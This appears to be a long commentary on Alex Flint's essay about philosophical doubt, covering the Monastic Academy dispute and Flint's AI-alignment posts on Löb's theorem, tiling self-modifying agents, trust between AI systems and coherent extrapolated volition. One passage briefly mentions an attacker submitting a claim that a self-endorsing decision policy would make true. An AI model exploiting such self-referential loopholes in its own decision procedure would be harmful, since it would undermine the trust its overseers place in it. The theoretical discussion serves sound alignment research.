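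He did not finish the task in his year there, and regrets it very much. He hopes to create a community, not necessarily one that looks like a monastery, where people can do research aimed at humanity's long-term future with similar safety and each go into the difficult questions only as deeply as they wish.

The steps are plausible for someone in severe distress, but not everyone needs them. The reader who made peace with the enigmas by doubting everything didn't mention any special setting. Flint gave that reader much milder advice, which was to notice when doubts were draining their energy and confidence and, if so, to set aside a block of time to look at them properly. Anyone can try that at home, and little is lost if it fails. His case for a protected community is strongest for people who have tried this and found the question too frightening to think about.

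One reader said these questions never play on their mind, and another said that plenty of people are perfectly satisfied with the answers they have. The second reader nearly always keeps a little doubt about their own senses, memory and thinking, but reports that it only makes them slightly more cautious in some situations. So a person can knowingly have the doubt and still function normally. Flint sensibly asked which answers satisfy people, but a few comments aren't enough to know how many people are satisfied and how many live with some doubt.

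### The dispute over the Monastic Academy

The monastery was the Monastic Academy, a Buddhist training centre in Vermont also known as MAPLE. In a reply to the essay, a former resident agreed that people in an ontological crisis need a place that will care for them, but called it "laughable at best" to describe the Academy as one. In this person's view, the Academy more often than not caused such crises.

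The commenter, a former resident, belonged to a small group of former residents and apprentices who had been interviewing other members of the community. The group had collected fifteen accounts of negative or strongly negative experiences, twelve from the previous two or three years. The commenter had heard or received six directly, and other members of the group had conducted the remaining interviews. People described panic attacks, mania, psychosis, flashbacks, unhealthy relations between teacher and students, and trouble returning to ordinary life. Some also said the training had benefited them. The commenter said the Academy had not checked on people who left in distress, and that the group had asked for outside mediation.

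This is testimony that nobody in the discussion checked independently, and it can't give us a rate of harm. *The High Control Dynamics at MAPLE*, a letter critical of the Academy, says that many hundreds of people have spent months or years there over more than fifteen years. The commenter didn't explain how the group chose whom to interview, so we can't treat the fifteen accounts as a representative sample. They aren't a full count either, because others reported negative experiences but refused to be interviewed. Favourable accounts can also be unrepresentative. *EA Buddhism Monastic Academy* comes from someone who joined in 2020 and still regards the head teacher as their teacher about six years later, and people who found the place harmful are less likely to stay that long.

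Flint didn't deny that people had left feeling very hurt. He said that the training had worked for him, and that beneath many difficult moments he had felt safer than ever before. He thought it is sometimes good to push through doubt and pain, and sometimes better to take them as a sign that something isn't working.

That is a fair description of his experience, but it doesn't explain how a student could tell which situation they are in. Someone whose whole picture of the world has stopped making sense is badly placed to judge, and may have to rely on the teachers whose conduct is in question. Flint's own standard was that a place should demonstrably take care of people, but his good experience shows that the Academy could do so for one person. The Academy also funded his work in 2022, the year after the essay, which matters when weighing his later statements about it.

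Another reader said that people should judge the school separately from the philosophical questions, and the former resident agreed. Nothing that happened in Vermont affects whether anyone can justify induction. But the school is harder to separate from Flint's proposal, because his year there is the main evidence he offers that such a setting works.

Flint's plan to combine the setting with important research may also add a risk. A commenter on *Briefly on MAPLE and the Broader Community* argues that a group recruiting people to have a huge impact on the world may excuse harm to its members for the sake of the mission. The commenter thinks a monastery for people who happen to care about such causes would be more relaxed, and more alarmed if it hurt anyone. Flint wants members to choose how deeply to go, but they may not feel free to hold back if they believe humanity's future depends on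 their work.

### Calming a doubt and answering it

Suppose a man on a train worries that he left the stove on. He could take a sedative, or he could ring a neighbour who can look through the kitchen window. Either might end the worry, but only the neighbour can tell him whether the stove is on. Flint says he wants to resolve doubts rather than paper over them, so he is hoping for something like the neighbour's call.

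It is hard to see how a monastery could provide that. A student might realize there that the demand for a final reason was a mistake. That would be a real answer, but the student could then explain it to others, who could check it without spending a year at the monastery. If the student can't explain it, neither they nor anyone else can easily tell whether it is an answer or only relief. Flint's own wariness of self-evidence is a reason to be careful here.

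Calm may still be enough for Flint's practical question. If a doubt that no argument can end is stopping someone from doing useful work, they lose nothing by being calmer about it. The risk is that the same training also calms doubts that evidence would settle, such as an engineer's doubt about a cable or a student's doubt about a teacher.

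## What do the enigmas have to do with AI alignment?

Flint's essay never mentions AI alignment. It comes closest when Flint hopes to create a safe community for "long-termist research" and to settle some of the technical and philosophical questions "that haunt us as a society", though he doesn't say which ones. He wants trustworthy reasoning so that he can reduce existential risk, but a surgeon could give a similar reason, so this connects the enigmas to alignment no more than to any other important work.

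Flint wants to approach such questions by treating Hume's arguments as advice on where not to look, and he compares them to the relativization barrier. The barrier comes from a 1975 result by Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay, who imagined computers that are given the answers to some extra set of questions. They showed that with one such set, every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, while with another set, some of these problems are not easy to solve. A proof method that works the same way whichever answers the computers are given therefore can't settle whether every such problem is easy for ordinary computers, the question known as P versus NP.

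Flint wrote three posts about AI in 2021 and 2022 that resemble the essay in places. He doesn't mention the enigmas in any of them, so the connection is a reader's interpretation.

### Concern about AI from few premises

In *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* (2021), Flint argues for concern about AI without assuming that AI systems will have goals or improve suddenly. Every powerful system people have built so far, such as a court or a search engine, stops working if the people inside it leave. AI may soon give us powerful systems that don't need people inside them. We are good at improving things we can tinker with, but we haven't been able to tinker with human minds, so part of every powerful system has stayed fixed. Without that fixed part, people could improve the whole system. Flint expects human power to grow quickly as a result, even if humans later lose it to the machines. Existential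 risk has grown along with human power over the past few thousand years, so by default he expects that risk to grow again.

He also argues that nobody has this under control. Companies seem to release machine learning systems as fast as economic incentives allow, and it would be a strange coincidence if that were also the wisest speed.

Someone may accept all this but still doubt that anything can be done. Flint replies that this is a very strong claim, because a single slightly effective action would refute it. If the doubter says that nobody could find such an action, Flint replies that a single successful way of searching would refute that too. "Around and around we could go with this", he writes, and asks what the real cause of the doubt is.

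In the essay, Flint uses almost the same words about asking "why should I believe it?", and again he turns from the argument to the person who has the doubt. But there each answer fails when the next question is asked, whereas here the same answer works every time, though it doesn't achieve much. A burglar can know that one combination opens a safe, and that some order of trying the combinations finds it at the first attempt, and still be unable to get in. Flint shows that nobody has proved the situation hopeless, but not that a search is likely to succeed.

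### The car that takes the slow route

*Agency and the unreliable autonomous car* (2021) is Flint's parable about a machine that reasons about its own reasoning. The car can take a fast route and arrive at 1pm, or a slow route and arrive at 2pm. It has an accurate map and an accurate model of its own program. The program lists every sentence of the form "if I take the fast route I will arrive at time X, and if I take the slow route I will arrive at time Y". X and Y can each be 1pm, 2pm or 3pm, so there are nine such sentences. The program shuffles them and goes through them in order, searching for a proof of each that is at most a million characters long. When it finds a proof, it stops searching and takes the route with the earlier arrival time in the proved sentence.

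Suppose the shuffle puts this misleading sentence, M, first: "If I take the fast route I will arrive at 3pm, and if I take the slow route I will arrive at 2pm."

The trouble comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states it for Peano arithmetic. For any sentence P, if the theory proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. So the theory can prove "if P is provable, then P" only for the sentences it proves anyway. This is surprising because proofs are supposed to establish truths, so we might expect the theory to prove it for every P.

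Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out the proof, which in words goes like this:

1. Using Gödel's method for making sentences refer to themselves, we construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P".
2. Suppose S is provable. Then the theory can prove "if S is provable, then P". It can also prove that S is provable, by checking the proof. Putting these together, it can prove P.
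3. So if S is provable, P is provable. We are assuming that if P is provable, then P. It follows that if S is provable, then P.
4. But that is what S says, so we have just proved S.
5. S is therefore provable, and by step 3 we get P.

To apply the theorem, the car needs to prove "if M is provable, then M". It can do this by examining its own program:

1. Suppose M is provable. The program will find the proof and take the slow route, because 2pm is earlier than 3pm.
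2. According to the map, the slow route gets the car there at 2pm, so the half of M about the slow route is true.
3. The car won't take the fast route. In formal logic, an if-then sentence is true whenever its "if" part is false, so "if I take the fast route I will arrive at 3pm" is true as well.
4. So if M is provable, M is true.

By Löb's theorem, the car can therefore prove M. It finds the proof and takes the slow route.

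Flint says M is false, since the fast route would have got the car there at 1pm. That is right about what would have happened, but M is true in the car's logic because the car never takes the fast route. The car reasons correctly, but its designers were wrong to use the "if" of formal logic to ask what would happen on each route. If the shuffle had first produced the sentence that gives 1pm for the fast route and 3pm for the slow one, the car could have proved that sentence by the same steps. It would then have taken the right route, but its proof would have given the wrong time for the slow one, because a proof of this kind gives no information about the route not taken.

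The parable retells a standard puzzle, the five-and-ten problem. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe an agent that can take a $5 or a $10 bill and takes the $10 unless it can prove that taking the $5 is better. With enough time to search, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5. Thinking longer doesn't help, and the agent can't learn from experience because it never takes the $10.

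A reader called JBlack pointed out an error in Flint's first version. The car originally searched for a proof that the sentence was consistent with its model of the world. Such a proof would also show that the model was consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent model of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so the car would have found no proofs. Flint changed the step so that the car searches for a proof of the sentence itself, though parts of the story still have the old wording.

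JBlack also objected that Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, whereas the car stops searching after a million characters. Flint replied that he hadn't looked into this much, but that Andrew Critch, a researcher who has worked on such problems, had written about the case with limited resources. Flint puts the chance that his technical argument is correct at about 85%. Critch's version of the theorem works once the length limit is large enough, but Levine lists how large it must be as an open problem, so it isn't clear that a million characters would be enough for Flint's car.

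If they weren't enough, the car would fail to prove M and move on, and it could still prove the correct sentence directly from the map. A car with more room to reason about itself could therefore make a worse decision.

The same reasoning can also have good results. Levine describes FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. If there is a proof that two FairBots will both cooperate, each will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so they do cooperate.

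The car and the FairBots aren't relying on circular justification, though it looks that way. They can work out from their programs that proving a certain sentence would make it true, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can make the bank fail. The man who lent money to a stranger had only the stranger's word that the stranger was honest. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) warns that an attacker could submit a risky claim that becomes true if a decision policy endorses it. This danger exists only if endorsement obeys the same logical rules as proof. Flint's first enigma is different, because expecting nature to stay regular doesn't make it so.

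Flint concludes that we shouldn't build cars like this one. He writes that we don't need to follow the car's reasoning from the inside, because we can step back and see that it fails to do what we want. If the essay is right, we can't do the same with our own reasoning as a whole, because we would have to use empiricism, mathematics or ethics to check all three.

### Can a reasoner trust its own proofs?

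Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff came up against Löb's theorem in 2013 while studying AI systems that build other AI systems. Their paper, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, models agents that approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, like a repeating tile pattern.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it is considering whether to build a faster copy that follows the same rule. It needs the copy because it can't work out in advance everything the copy will prove, so it has to have a general guarantee that whatever the copy proves safe really is safe. But the copy uses the same logic, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove "if this is provable, then it is true" only for sentences it can already prove. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, means the agent would have to do all the copy's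 work before it could prove that building the copy is safe.

We could add an axiom that everything the agent's original logic proves is true. The agent could then trust a copy without the axiom, but not an exact copy of itself, because Löb's theorem also applies to the stronger logic. Each generation would have to reason with a weaker logic than its parent. Calling the extra assumption a belief about the logic instead of an axiom doesn't help. If the agent relies on the belief when it acts, an exact copy will too, and the agent has no guarantee about reasoning that relies on the belief.

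This closely resembles Flint's second enigma, although he doesn't draw the connection. People trust arithmetic and use it to build bridges without a proof that it is sound, but an agent that acts only on proofs can't do this. If Flint is right that our confidence comes from somewhere outside the formal system, this agent shows what happens to a reasoner without that source.

People have proposed machines similar to Flint's car, which he jokes only alien engineers would have designed. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) cites Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, which rewrites its own code once an internal search proves the change is worthwhile.

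A natural way around the obstacle is to stop requiring proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities. They say an agent trusts its future self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self. They study agents that choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in.

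They prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its decisions at different moments don't work against each other. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent's trust comes from "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". In a stronger theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision procedure without knowing which actions it will choose. But it still has to know how good its best choice will be, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

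So the agent no longer needs a proof that its reasoning is sound, but it does need other beliefs about itself that are hard to justify. This supports Flint's suspicion that trust in our own reasoning has to start somewhere. It also shows that some starting points require stronger assumptions than others, which his essay doesn't discuss.

Demski has since relaxed the earlier paper's assumption that an agent's attempts to modify itself always work. In *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), he describes a follow-up in which any action may disrupt the agent's thinking. He has also turned to trust between humans and AI. In *Abram Demski*, his mentor page for the research programme MATS, he models human inquiry and AI progress as two logical inductors and asks when one should trust the other. A logical inductor assigns prices to mathematical sentences that nobody has proved or refuted yet.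 It sets them so that no trader with limited computing power and limited risk can make unlimited profits.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that self-improving AI systems lack a faithful model of how they work, how they make errors and how they respond to their own modifications. Such a model might well help, but Flint's car had an accurate model of its own behaviour and used it to prove that it should take the slow route.

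### Borrowing wisdom from the future

Flint's *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* (December 2022) is closer to the third enigma, because it is about how an AI could find out what is good when its makers don't know. It examines a proposal from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew more. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, known as coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and should act where those wishes agree.

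Flint agrees that an AI should follow the wisdom people would gain by growing in this way. But he thinks four questions stand between the idea and a working system:

- **What kind of thing can become wiser?** If we gave a robot vacuum cleaner a bigger map and a better planner, it would clean more floors, but it would never ask whether clean floors matter.
- **What should the AI look at in the wiser person?** CEV looks at what the person would want. Few people would let an AI act on what the person would dream, and Flint asks for a principle that explains why wants are a better guide.
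- **How detailed must a model of a person be?** A table of how often one word follows another in Flint's tweets is clearly too crude to grow wise. He doesn't know how to tell whether a large language model would be good enough.
- **What surroundings make a person wiser?** Researchers who believed in astrology might build a simulated world in which the planets really do control people's lives. Someone who lived there for ages would come out believing in astrology.

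Yudkowsky had noticed part of the problem. He wrote that calling a procedure "volition-extrapolating" doesn't make it so, since we could give that name to one that imagines Fred as a potted plant and decodes his waving leaves. He also wanted the AI to stop or call a programmer if its picture of people's wishes became too chaotic. That check would catch a model that gave random answers, but not the astrologers' mistake, because their simulated sage might be clear and consistent. As Flint understands CEV, real wisdom might seem alien to its designers, so they shouldn't check the result against their own intuitions, but without that check they would have no easy way to tell wisdom from nonsense.

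Flint says that if we don't know the answers to the four questions, an AI can't find them by working out what we mean when we tell it to carry out CEV, because our instruction will have no clear meaning. He calls the attempt to build machines wiser than ourselves the "wisdom backflip". He argues that each time we try to use our future wisdom, we have to make difficult design choices now, without it.

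In the comments, Flint made a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's account of ethics. As Flint summarises it, there is something we value, it isn't arbitrary, and that is what goodness is. He found this helpful, but he couldn't learn from it how to find that thing, check it or build it into an AI.

Demski replied that each layer of indirection can still make progress if people design it well. He feels quite hopeless about programming an AI directly with what is good, partly because people would probably get it wrong. He is less pessimistic about an AI that learns people's values, and even less so about one that also gets feedback on how well it is learning them. He doesn't claim that more layers lead to perfection, and he thinks the approach fails if people can't supply enough good information at each level. He also favors indirection for a political reason, which is that someone who programs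 in their own idea of the good is installing a dictator, even if a good one, because other people had no proper say.

The layers resemble a regress of reasons. We consult our wiser selves to decide what is good, but we need a procedure to decide what counts as wiser, and a further standard to choose the procedure. Engineers have to stop somewhere, so the chain ends at a choice somebody makes with the wisdom they have. Yudkowsky adds a loop, because he wants the procedure to consider how people would wish to be extrapolated and to be able to rewrite itself. This might repair a decent first attempt, just as he thinks people can improve their reasoning from within, but it wouldn't repair one like the potted plant.

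Demski can accept that the chain has to end in a human choice, but he and Flint disagree about whether extra layers make that choice easier. A patient who can't treat her own illness may still be able to choose a good doctor, which takes some judgement but much less than practising medicine. Flint speaks of a "conservation of wisdom", as if the judgement we need never shrinks. His four questions show that we would still need a good deal of judgement, but not that we would need as much as we would to write down what is good ourselves. However, the patient can find out whether the doctor's other patients recovered, while the designers of CEV would have no earlier cases to look at. If Flint is right, they couldn't rely on their own judgement of the result either.
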